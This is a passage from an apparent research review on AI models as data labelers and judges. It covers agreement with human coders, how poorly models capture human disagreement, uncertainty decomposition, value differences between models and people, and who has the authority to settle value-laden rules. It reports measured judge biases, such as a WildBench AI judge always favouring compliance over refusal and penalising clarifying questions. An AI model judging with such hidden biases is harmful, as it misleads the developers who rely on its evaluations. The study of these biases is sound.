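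Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowdworkers, each of whom labelled 20 texts. The crowdworkers, too, disagreed more on texts that divided the models or the researchers. But they agreed with the researchers much less than the models did, and on the easy texts that the specialists labelled, they agreed with one another only 60% of the time. This low agreement probably comes from carelessness or lack of training, since ambiguity can't explain it.

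The researchers then tried to improve one of the rules, which was for finding discussion of an adversary's domestic politics in foreign-policy records. Alpha among the three people had been about 0.27. They wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and advice on mixed cases. When the three people labelled the same texts again, alpha among them rose to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, did worse with the longer instructions. The three people had written the new rules and already knew the texts, which may explain some of their improvement but not the models' improvement.

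Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a person and a capable model disagree, the human label should not automatically take precedence. They recommend that researchers label a small random sample themselves, use disagreement among several models to find more borderline texts, and revise the codebook until further changes no longer help. If some texts remain ambiguous, they suggest reporting a range. For example, if 300 of 1,000 texts clearly fit a category, 600 clearly don't, and 100 could go either way, the category's share is between 30% and 40%.

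The study has important limits. Its authors were the human coders, and they worked without training, a pilot round or any discussion of difficult texts. They did this to give people and models the same information, but they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. In the studies with lower agreement, a model could match people by reaching an alpha of just 0.28. The codebooks were also reconstructed with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested. The result from another study, for which the original codebook was available, is somewhat reassuring on this point, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who had 0.45 among themselves.

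Most of the 14 tasks asked what a text was about, so the result may not apply to judgments of how good something is. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI judges and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, agreement between AI judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. On two rubrics that were more subjective, it was 58% and 66% as high.

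AI labelers also make mistakes on items where people agree. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, GPT-4-turbo, a model now long out of date, rated code summaries and fell significantly short of human agreement even on items with high consensus. Sending only contested items to people would leave such errors in place.

### Do AI labelers reproduce the spread of human opinion?

If we use disagreement among models to find the texts that divide people, we will miss many of them. On the texts that split Nakamura and colleagues, disagreement among the models averaged about 0.25, roughly what 13 models produce when they divide 11 to 2. Some of those human splits may have been one person's mistakes, but judging by the models' labels alone, many of the texts would have seemed nearly settled.

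Most developers use one AI labeler, not 13, and repeated answers from a single model are a weaker guide to how much people disagree. Inoshita and colleagues asked each of four models about 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. They measured the spread of each model's answers and of people's answers using entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and rises as answers vary more. The correlation between the two was only 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on human labels from the same collection, reached 0.47.

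For the other sentences, people and models rated emotional qualities such as pleasantness from 1 to 5. Qwen3-8B had the lowest average error of the four models, largely because its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale. Their standard deviations were 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people. A developer choosing by average error would have picked this model despite its narrow range of ratings. The other three models used the disapproval label too often on the Reddit comments.

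These were small or inexpensive models, and Inoshita and colleagues point out that sampling one model repeatedly differs from asking different people. A fairer test is to ask the model to predict how people would divide. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. On items that strongly divided people, asking the model for a percentage gave a better estimate of the division in 98% of comparisons. Counting repeated answers was usually better at finding the majority's label, so a developer who cares only about matching the majority may choose the method that captures less of the disagreement.

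Training models to solve problems with a single checkable answer seems to make this worse. On the strongly divided items, these "reasoning models" beat comparable models in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of cases where the two kinds of model differed, and in 85% of them the reasoning model treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way. The models date from early 2025, and current ones may do better, but increasing model size improved predictions of the majority's label more than predictions of how people would divide.

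Training on human labels helped on some tasks but not all. For hate speech, a small model's predictions after training on people's individual labels had a correlation of 0.55 with how much people disagreed, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted larger model. For preferences between chatbot replies, neither approach worked well. The best prompted model reached 0.23, and the trained models reached 0.02 at most.

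AI judges also tend to pick a winner whether or not people agree on one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' collections, an AI judge preferred one reply in 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed on and in 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. In the other collection, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. Ordinary reward models, which give each reply a single score, could not identify the pairs people disagreed on. Reward models that predicted a range of scores did slightly better than chance.

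The alternative annotator test's preference for the majority matters most when a panel is divided. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated a similar test on a pool of annotators split into a larger and a smaller group with different views. An AI labeler that followed the larger group usually passed, even if its labels were somewhat noisier than people's. One that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if its labels were less noisy.

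### Two kinds of uncertainty

When people really disagree, the right label may be a distribution, such as 60% "dismissive" and 40% "not dismissive". *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that such a distribution is itself the correct answer, not a noisy version of a single correct label. If so, an AI labeler can be right about a divided group by predicting the 60/40 split.

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons, which Lail (2026) tries to separate in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in people's answers and remains however many labels a developer collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing what people would say, and more labels reduce it.

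Lail's method counts an AI judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels. It estimates that number from labels the developer already has, then adds any human labels for the item. Suppose the judge predicts that half of users would call a reply dismissive, and this prediction counts as two labels. With no human labels for that reply, the developer's belief about the true share is a Beta(1,1) distribution, in which every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the judge makes the same prediction about another reply and 98 people then split 49 to 49, the belief about that reply is Beta(50,50), which puts the true share near half.

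In both cases, the best prediction for the next label is 50/50. Its entropy is −½ ln ½ − ½ ln ½ = 0.693 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and this is the highest possible value with two labels. The entropy divides into two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I

Here m is the prediction, p is the unknown true distribution of people's answers, and H is entropy. E[H(p)] is the average entropy over the values p might have, and it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is how much the developer can expect to learn about p from the next label, and it measures epistemic uncertainty.

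| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.500 | 0.688 |
| Epistemic part | 0.193 | 0.005 |
| Prediction after one more "dismissive" label | 66.7% | 50.5% |

Under Beta(1,1), the aleatoric part is only 0.5 because people may turn out to mostly agree, as they would if the true share were 5% or 95%. Under Beta(50,50), almost all the uncertainty is disagreement that the developer already knows about. A system that escalates items with high total uncertainty would treat the two replies alike, although a new label would move the first prediction by almost 17 percentage points and the second by half a point.

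Lail first tested the method on simulated dice, whose true probabilities are known. An OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how 100 rolls of each would turn out. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to almost complete. Up to ten actual rolls then stood in for human labels. A die that lands on all three sides equally often represents a divided group, and a heavily loaded die represents a group that mostly agrees.

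The method separated the two kinds of uncertainty fairly well. The aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.45 with the true spread of the rolls and −0.12 with the prediction error. The epistemic estimate correlated at 0.66 with the error and 0.08 with the spread. As more rolls came in, the average epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric one stayed at about 0.86. The test was favourable because Lail told the method how informative each description was, and a developer would seldom have such a good clue.

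The model's own confidence was almost useless:

| Description of the die | Average error (0 to 2) | Stated confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Says only that the die is weighted | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Nearly complete | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The model may have reported high confidence because an even guess was the best available without any information. Giving extra rolls to the dice with the lowest stated confidence did no better than choosing dice at random.

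Lail's other experiment used real disagreement from ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Lail withheld half of the labels for scoring and revealed up to ten of the others for each pair. The same model predicted how people would divide. Its stated confidence averaged 90 out of 100, but its predictions were about three times as far from the human answers as the two halves of the human labels were from each other. Lail then tested several rules for choosing a tenth of the pairs to get more labels, and measured how much closer those labels brought the estimates to the withheld labels.

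| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing the pairs with the highest total uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty did much better, but so did simply labelling the least-labelled pairs first, and the difference between those two is well within the noise. All the pairs were about equally unfamiliar to the model, so the epistemic ranking depended almost entirely on how many labels each pair already had. The 15.0 was also exploratory. Lail's planned main comparison used a related score, which removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive.

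Other attempts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty have had mixed results. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of emotions in photographs of faces, disagreement among annotators correlated with both the aleatoric estimate (0.66) and the epistemic one (0.59). *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) used an epistemic score of the same type as Lail's to choose which texts to label for training. Performance collapsed, but it remained stable when texts were chosen by total uncertainty or at random. For now, a developer with uneven numbers of labels may do just as well by counting the labels as by estimating epistemic uncertainty.

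### What to do about a known division

When 98 people have split 49 to 49 over a reply, asking one more is a waste of money. The developer still has to decide what the chatbot should do, and the vote count doesn't settle that.

If people don't decide these cases, the AI judge decides them by default. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of replies that annotators disagreed about, where one reply did what the user asked and the other refused. The AI judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. They then examined the 50 prompts in WildBench, a test of chatbots, that seemed most likely to divide people. In 21 of them, the choice was between complying and refusing, and WildBench's AI judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, one chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that chatbot lost five times. A developer who made a chatbot more cautious,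 or more likely to ask questions, would get a lower score on prompts like these.

Zhang and colleagues suggest removing items that annotators disagree on from general tests. A developer could also count them as ties, follow the majority, or give extra weight to people who object. Oesterling and colleagues propose adding smaller groups' distinctive rules to the majority's, so that a system flags anything that any of the groups would consider harmful. Their method can only make a policy stricter, so it would suit a children's site better than a forum for novelists. Each user can choose a preferred length or layout, but when people disagree about values, the developer also has to ask who is entitled to settle the matter.

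If grieving users are evenly split on unrequested advice, someone has to decide whether the chatbot should offer coping steps, leave them out or ask first. One such decision can cover thousands of cases. If the rule is to ask first, an AI labeler can check whether each reply follows it, and annotators would have much less to disagree about.

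## Should judgments that depend on values stay with people?

Whether a chatbot should give a grieving user advice she didn't ask for depends partly on how one weighs comfort, candour and practical help. People who want to keep such judgments away from AI labelers may have any of three worries. The labelers' judgments may reflect different values from people's. They may agree with people for different reasons, and so disagree when the cases change. Or they may have no standing to decide, even if they would decide exactly as people do. A developer can test for the first two problems and may be able to train them away, but even a perfect score on those tests would not give an AI labeler standing to decide.

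### Do AI models hold different values from people?

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about religion, politics, money and social life. The models answered 242 of its questions, each under 625 backgrounds that varied pressures such as economic hardship and social norms. The researchers converted the answers into scores on ten basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, tradition, benevolence, power and stimulation (a taste for novelty and excitement). These scores place each person or model in a ten-dimensional space, where the distance between any two measures how much their values differ.

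The average distance between people was 0.527. Of 12 leading models, nine were at least 0.92 from the average person, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 away. Ten smaller open models ranged from 0.41 to 1.15. Most of the leading models were closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Only about a tenth of the survey's respondents were of this type.

These distances may be somewhat inflated, because people answered the survey once, about their own lives, while the models answered under hundreds of invented pressures. The pattern may also be weakening. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among the newest models in the comparison, were only 0.61 and 0.64 from the average person, and their answers varied much more than those of the other leading models.

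*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to show the opposite. The researchers gave ten models and 47 Americans a values questionnaire and a set of dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. In one, a mother learns that her former partner will take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house to play on a bouncy castle, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. Each possible response expresses a different value. For example, she could insist on a say in all such plans or focus on how much fun the child will have. The average human and model profiles correlated at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the dilemmas.

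This is partly because correlation ignores how strongly someone holds a value. Suppose the average person scores −0.2 on power, 0 on security and 0.2 on benevolence, and a model scores −0.6, 0 and 0.6. The correlation is 1, but the two profiles are 0.57 apart. Huang and colleagues say most of the separation they saw was of this kind, where models ranked the values as people do but gave higher scores.

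This can't fully reconcile the two studies, because they also disagree about which values the models hold. Stimulation came first for most of the leading models in the World Values Survey comparison, but the models Huang and colleagues tested showed little preference for it and favoured benevolence, self-direction and concern for everyone's welfare. The results evidently depend heavily on the questionnaire. Questionnaires also predict choices poorly. The values that models professed correlated at only 0.32 with the values they acted on in the dilemmas, and the correlation for people was little higher, at 0.41.

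Both studies did find that models vary less than people. In the dilemmas, every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99, whether the developers were American or Chinese. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this variation among people is noise, since each person answered only about 107 dilemmas, and people who saw the same dilemma twice gave the same answer just 69% of the time. But noise is unlikely to explain why some people had nearly opposite priorities. A developer who replaces a varied panel of people with ten AI labelers from ten companies may get something close to a single opinion.

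Questions about right and wrong are closer to what labelers do. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their ratings with those of an earlier national sample of Americans. The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing roughly as people did, but they rated cruelty, cheating and coercion more harshly, and disloyalty, disobedience and acts that people find degrading more leniently. The widest gap was over loyalty, as when an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models' ratings leaned liberal, since in American surveys liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all the concerns more evenly.

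For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. If that trend has continued, developers cannot count on better models to close the gap. But Kirgis calls the results preliminary. They depend on a single sample of people from about a decade earlier, and they don't show which stage of training causes the difference. Kirgis suggests that models may give loyalty less weight because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

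A developer may well want a labeler that is stricter about cruelty than the public is, so a difference from the public's average isn't necessarily a fault. It becomes a problem when the labeler is supposed to represent the public's views but represents someone else's. To look for this, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, compared models' answers about what matters in an AI system with those of 140 people who work on AI and a sample of up to 607 people that matched the US population. The table gives average correlations for the eight models whose answers were most consistent.

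| Task | With the US sample | With AI practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the five most important of 12 values | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Rate each value in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Choose between two values that conflict | 0.84 | 0.86 |

When asked about values in the abstract, the models picked the same five as the practitioners: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public ranked performance second, but it was not among the models' five. Yamani and colleagues suspect that developers' own values influence the models. On more specific questions, however, the models matched the public about as well as they matched the practitioners. Their priorities also changed with the form of the question. When forced to choose, they put fairness and privacy above performance, but when they ranked concrete requirements for a piece of software, performance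 came first or second in three of the four settings.

General claims about "the values of AI" are therefore a weak basis for deciding who should label what. A developer worried about a difference in values will learn more by giving the actual labelling task to both the AI labeler and a panel of the people concerned. There is stronger evidence that AI labels vary less than people's, which matters most when the developer wants to know how people disagree.

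### The same verdict for different reasons

Models and people may reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested this on 500 moral questions. Three people and seven models judged each question and gave reasons, mostly by choosing from a fixed list. The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the questions.

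In one question, somebody asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and he answers that he doesn't have to, because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people classed it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll, while all the models classed it as morally wrong. The same pattern appeared across the questions about duties and excuses, where people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%) and the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. When people named the principles at stake in these questions, they cited promise-keeping most often, and the models cited it far less.

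But people also differ about reasons. The table shows how much labelers' stated reasons overlapped, where 1 means two labelers always chose the same reasons.

| Reasons for | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs: principles at stake | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Duties and excuses: principles at stake | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Duties and excuses: what is wrong with the excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
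| Fairness: why an expectation is reasonable or not | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The reasons given by a person and a model overlapped somewhat less than those given by two people, but the gap is small compared with the disagreement among people. A rule that excluded labelers for having different reasons would exclude most people too. The high overlap among the models' reasons is more worrying. On a panel of people, one member's odd reasoning may offset another's, but several AI labelers that share a habit of condemning the whole situation will make the same mistakes.

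Labels seldom include reasons, so a difference in reasoning matters only when it changes the verdict. Suppose the driver says instead that he needn't pay because he borrowed the car. That is just as irrelevant to the toll, so people who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant would reject this one too. A labeler that rejected the first excuse only because of the theft would have no reason to reject this one. A difference in reasoning may also have changed the verdict on a seller who said he deserved a customer's recommendation because he had sold him a nice truck. All three people thought this was reasonable to expect, but the leading models did not. Machidon and colleagues suggest that the models judged whether the seller was formally entitled to the recommendation, while people saw ordinary give and take.

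The people in this study came from a pool of five annotators with a broadly Central European background, and the researchers had picked questions that depended on moral considerations. Machidon and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. A developer could test this more directly by changing the morally relevant detail in a case, having people and the AI labeler judge both versions, and checking whether their verdicts change together.

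### Can a judgment be broken into checkable steps?

Someone who accepts all this evidence might still say that it describes badly specified tasks. The developer can ask an AI labeler whether a reply mentions that the woman's friends have stopped calling, whether it compares her loss with other people's, and whether it gives advice before asking a question, rather than whether it is "dismissive". The labeler can answer each of these specific questions while relying little on its own values.

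How well this works depends on what the label is meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale of subjectivity. One end covers facts anyone can observe, such as the length of a video or the number of times a name appears in a document. The middle covers patterns that written guidelines can define fairly well, such as what a picture shows, though some pictures will be ambiguous. The other end covers judgments that require people to draw on their own experience and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. A label for that remark is evidence of how someone reacts to it.

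Kraus and Kroll use three sentences about religion to show that items within a single task can fall at different points on this scale. "Easter is a Christian holiday" is clearly a statement of fact, while a claim that the most peaceful religions come from India is clearly an evaluation. The third sentence, a remark about the misery in some men's eyes that ends "Bless them!", falls between the two. Kraus and Kroll expect annotators to disagree about whether it is evaluative religious speech, depending partly on where the annotators live and who they are.

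They also retell a story about what can happen when researchers use definitions to eliminate such differences. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote rules for sorting television programmes by violence, precise enough for annotators to agree. The annotators agreed, and the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur clips, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Each step was checkable, but the overall result no longer measured what viewers mean by violence. An AI labeler would have applied those rules faster and at least as consistently, with equally useless results.

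The objection is partly right. Many judgments that sound like matters of value contain factual questions that AI can answer, and a clearer codebook can greatly increase agreement. But someone has to establish that the codebook's steps together measure the intended quality. For "dismissive", that means collecting the reactions of people who received such replies. If the steps predict those reactions well, an AI labeler can apply them until users or their expectations change. For systems whose decisions users have to accept, such as filters for toxic language, Kraus and Kroll advise training and testing on those users' preferences.

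### Who is entitled to decide?

There would still be an argument for asking a representative panel whether a chatbot may speak as a user's dead mother, even if an AI labeler passed all these tests and predicted the panel's answer perfectly, because on Coyne's account accuracy does not give the labeler authority. Writers on courts and public services have explained more fully what would be lost by not asking people.

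One loss is the ability to revise judgments. *Judge AI* (2026), a case study of language models as judges in court, warns that today's social consensus may later break down, and that human judges should keep ultimate control if it does. A labeler that predicts what people would have said before such a change cannot take part in it. The panel's members might change their minds after hearing one another's arguments or meeting someone who had used such a chatbot.

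Handing these judgments to AI also leaves no one to answer for the decision. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a humanitarian aid system in which people set the weights for different needs, the software ranks the applicants, and a person makes the final judgment. The software may queue cases for review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". The stated reason is that the last word should belong to a human being whom people can ask "why?"

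There are practical arguments for letting AI make some of these judgments. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) examines whether AI models track people's judgments of what is reasonable, a common legal standard. It points out that if they do, litigation could become much quicker and cheaper. A right to a human decision is little use to someone who can't afford to go to court, and a fair, cheap AI decision may serve that person better than none. People's explanations can also be poor or untrue, and reviewers short of time may approve whatever is in front of them. *AllotNet* doesn't treat human oversight as a guarantee, and its weights are readable, so its ranking may be easier to explain than an official's hunch.

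The reply, if it succeeds, works best where a settled standard exists but people can't reach anyone who will apply it. It is weaker where the standard is disputed, as with the dead mother's voice. Cheap verdicts don't help there, because the affected people disagree about what the verdicts should enforce, and they need somebody who can hear objections and change the rule.

Labelling also differs from judging in court. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares the two, drawing on a long debate in legal philosophy about how much freedom judges have when the law doesn't settle a case. A judge decides relatively few cases, and precedents develop slowly enough for others to review and correct them. An annotator makes many small choices that hardly anyone examines, and training can then repeat the result across millions of conversations. Requiring a hearing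 for every label would be unworkable, but it makes more sense to require one for the rules that govern thousands of labels and for verdicts that deny a particular person something.

A further objection is that the people who label now have no better claim to decide than an AI labeler does. Hired annotators seldom represent the people a chatbot affects, and a crowdworker who has never lost a parent has no more right than an AI labeler to settle what grieving users should hear. This is a good argument against keeping paid annotators for the sake of legitimacy, but it doesn't give the AI labeler any authority. A developer who cares about legitimacy has to get these judgments from a representative panel, from the users themselves, or from named people within the company who will defend the rule in public.

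### People write the criteria and AI applies them

If authority matters most for rules, people can write the criteria and leave the thousands of applications to AI. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, has built a prototype that works this way. A "nugget" is one piece of information that a good answer should contain or avoid. The procedure runs as follows:

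1. An expert reads answers from several AI systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights passages or writes notes on what matters.
2. The expert marks each point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. A language model rewrites the point as a question that makes sense by itself. It may not add points of its own, and the expert can edit the wording.
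4. The expert sees which answers the question would match, with quotations, and makes it broader or narrower.
5. The language model checks every answer against every nugget and grades the match from 1 to 5. The grades and the expert's categories together produce a score for each system.
6. The expert inspects the resulting ranking, and can change the weights or look at the effect of a single nugget.

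In Dietz's example about the worldwide demand for avocados, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and notes that crime has risen because avocados are popular. The language model turns this into a question about how growing demand has contributed to crime and problems for law enforcement there.

Dietz's procedure deliberately has the expert commit to a view first, because people who see an AI model's verdict before forming their own tend to accept it, even when it is wrong. People also get tired, change their standards along the way and miss details when they must give a long answer a single score without help. In Dietz's procedure, each criterion can be traced to something a person highlighted, wrote or edited.

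For the grieving woman, a counsellor might highlight "everyone goes through this", note that it makes her loss sound ordinary, and mark it as something to avoid. The language model might turn that into the question "Does the reply suggest that her loss is a common experience?" When the counsellor checks the results, she may find that the question also matches "many people find the first months the hardest", which she considers comforting. She can then narrow the question, a value judgment she probably would not have known she needed to make until she saw the example.

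Dietz describes the tool without measuring how well it works, so there is no evidence yet that its rankings are more accurate than those of an ordinary AI judge. In the last step, an expert who adjusts the weights until the ranking matches her general impression may simply be restoring her first opinion, with a table of nuggets to support it. If a second expert wrote nuggets separately, comparing the two rankings would show how much they depend on who wrote the nuggets.

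It also matters who writes the criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compares criteria written by experts, ordinary users and language models, and treats them as complementary. A counsellor knows which phrases tend to end a conversation, but bereaved users may care about something she would never list. Letting a language model propose criteria saves work, but Dietz warns that it weakens the protection against AI models grading one another by their own standards.

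### Where value choices come back

Applying written criteria still takes judgment. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A chatbot might list possible causes, including a brain tumour, or tell the user to see a doctor, or offer reassurance and suggest more sleep. An annotator might want replies that are accurate, refer people to experts and avoid causing anxiety. All three aims are reasonable, and the best reply depends on which matters most.

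To find out how often this happens, Buyl and colleagues took two large public collections of paired replies and a list of 21 principles from another project. GPT-4o judged which reply each principle favoured, if either. There are three possible results for a pair:

- The principles agree, because at least one favours a reply and none favours the other.
- They conflict, because at least two favour different replies.
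- They are silent, because none favours either reply.

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. At that rate, the labeler would have to decide which principle should take priority in 3,750 to 5,000 of 25,000 comparisons. Where no principle applied, the labeler could choose on any grounds.

Even when the principles agreed, human annotators went against them in 29% of pairs in one collection and 14% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The annotators were not working from this list of principles and may have noticed something it leaves out. GPT-4o went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but it was also used to determine what they implied, so the low rate mostly reflects its consistency with itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not have this advantage, went against the principles in 9% and 7% of the pairs, respectively.

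A longer, more detailed document doesn't solve the problem either. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. They generated over 300,000 requests that pit one reasonable value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. In another, a user wants an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters, without a moral. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the whole specification and judged whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with it.

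Any two of these AI judges gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.42. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges interpreted the same principles differently. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the judges would probably disagree less on ordinary ones. But the results show what happens when a specification is hard to apply.

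How a developer combines such verdicts is a choice about values, because neither the specification nor the judges' accuracy determines which rule to use. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed to comply in 9.7% of cases if a majority of the judges had to object to a reply, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough. A developer who fears harmful replies will be inclined to count every objection, while one who fears needless refusals will prefer the majority rule.

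*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two remedies from American law. One is to tell the model how to interpret a rule, much as courts follow established principles for reading statutes. The other is to find rules that models apply inconsistently and rewrite them, as legislatures and government agencies do. Early results suggest that both make interpretation more consistent.

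Applying a rule consistently doesn't settle which interpretation of it is right. Suppose a rule forbids the chatbot from ever pretending to be human, and consider the woman who asks it to speak as her mother. The rule may allow this if read literally, because she knows she is talking to a machine and nobody is deceiving her. But it may forbid this if its purpose is to stop people from growing attached to a person who isn't there. An AI labeler can apply either reading to every such conversation. If its instructions don't specify one, it will still produce a label, and the developer may not notice that it chose a reading. To guard against this, the developer can have the labeler report when criteria conflict or none applies. The people responsible for the rule can then settle a few of those cases and write down their decisions for the labeler to apply to the rest.

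## Are AI judges less reliable when the thing judged is new?

Rubrics and test sets come from cases people have already seen. The first time someone asks a chatbot to speak as her dead mother, the rubric may not cover the request, and the developer has probably never tested the AI judge on anything like it. This is a reason to have people judge new cases, but "new" can mean two things.

An item is unfamiliar if it is unlike the cases the judge saw in training or the developer tested it on. A physics calculation that nobody has done before is unfamiliar, but the judge only has to decide whether the answer is correct. A judgment can also be about newness itself, such as whether a short story has an original plot, even if the judge has seen many short stories. Both kinds of newness are present when a developer tests an AI judge on human papers and then uses it to rate the originality of research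 ideas written by AI.

### Research questions

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) compared research questions written by AI with questions that scientists had pursued. For each of 746 recent computer science papers, they used AI models to identify the earlier work that had most influenced it and to reconstruct its research questions. Six models then read the earlier work and wrote five questions of their own, which two AI judges scored.

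In each of 50 cases, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of five questions from GPT-5.5. They chose the less obvious question without knowing which was which. The AI judges made the same comparison.

| Who judged | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
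| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts and the AI judges clearly leaned in opposite directions overall, but agreement on individual cases was low both within and between the two groups. The experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, compared with about 49% expected by chance, given their overall leanings. The AI judges agreed with the experts in 22% to 40% of cases, only a few points more than chance.

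The experts found many of the AI questions narrow, more like small changes to a background paper than directions for research. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore had the judges score how closely each question was tied to a single paper, dataset or metric. The judges rated the authors' questions less narrow in 82% and 90% of cases. These ratings matched the first expert's choices 72% to 76% of the time, which Sinhahajari and colleagues take as evidence that the judges had been overlooking narrowness. But they matched the second expert's choices only 46% to 50% of the time. A judge that always picked the authors' question would have matched the first expert 78% of the time and the second 56%. Asking about narrowness reversed the judges' preference, but this doesn't show that they could tell which AI questions the experts would like.

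In a second test, new instructions led Gemini 3.1 Pro to write broader questions. The Gemini judge scored them as less narrow but also less original (1.90 instead of 2.39 on a scale from 0 to 3), so its originality scores may partly reflect narrowness. The experts still preferred the authors' questions, in 62% and 56% of cases.

The authors' questions had some advantages. They came from published, well-cited papers, so the experts may have recognised some as ideas that had worked out. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also worded them, so a preference for its own outputs can't explain why Gemini favoured GPT-5.5's questions when judging.

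### Hypotheses rated by thousands of scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a much larger panel in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate hypotheses that 26 AI models had proposed for the puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The 5,259 scientists who gave usable ratings typically rated five hypotheses each, from 1 to 9, for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Three AI judges rated the same hypotheses with the same rubric.

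No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any of the three qualities. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale.

Two of the judges also rated hypotheses for 5,000 puzzles, this time including the authors' own. For novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The two groups scored about the same on feasibility and probability. The judges may have been right that the AI hypotheses were more novel, but the scientists' ratings can't confirm this because they covered only AI hypotheses.

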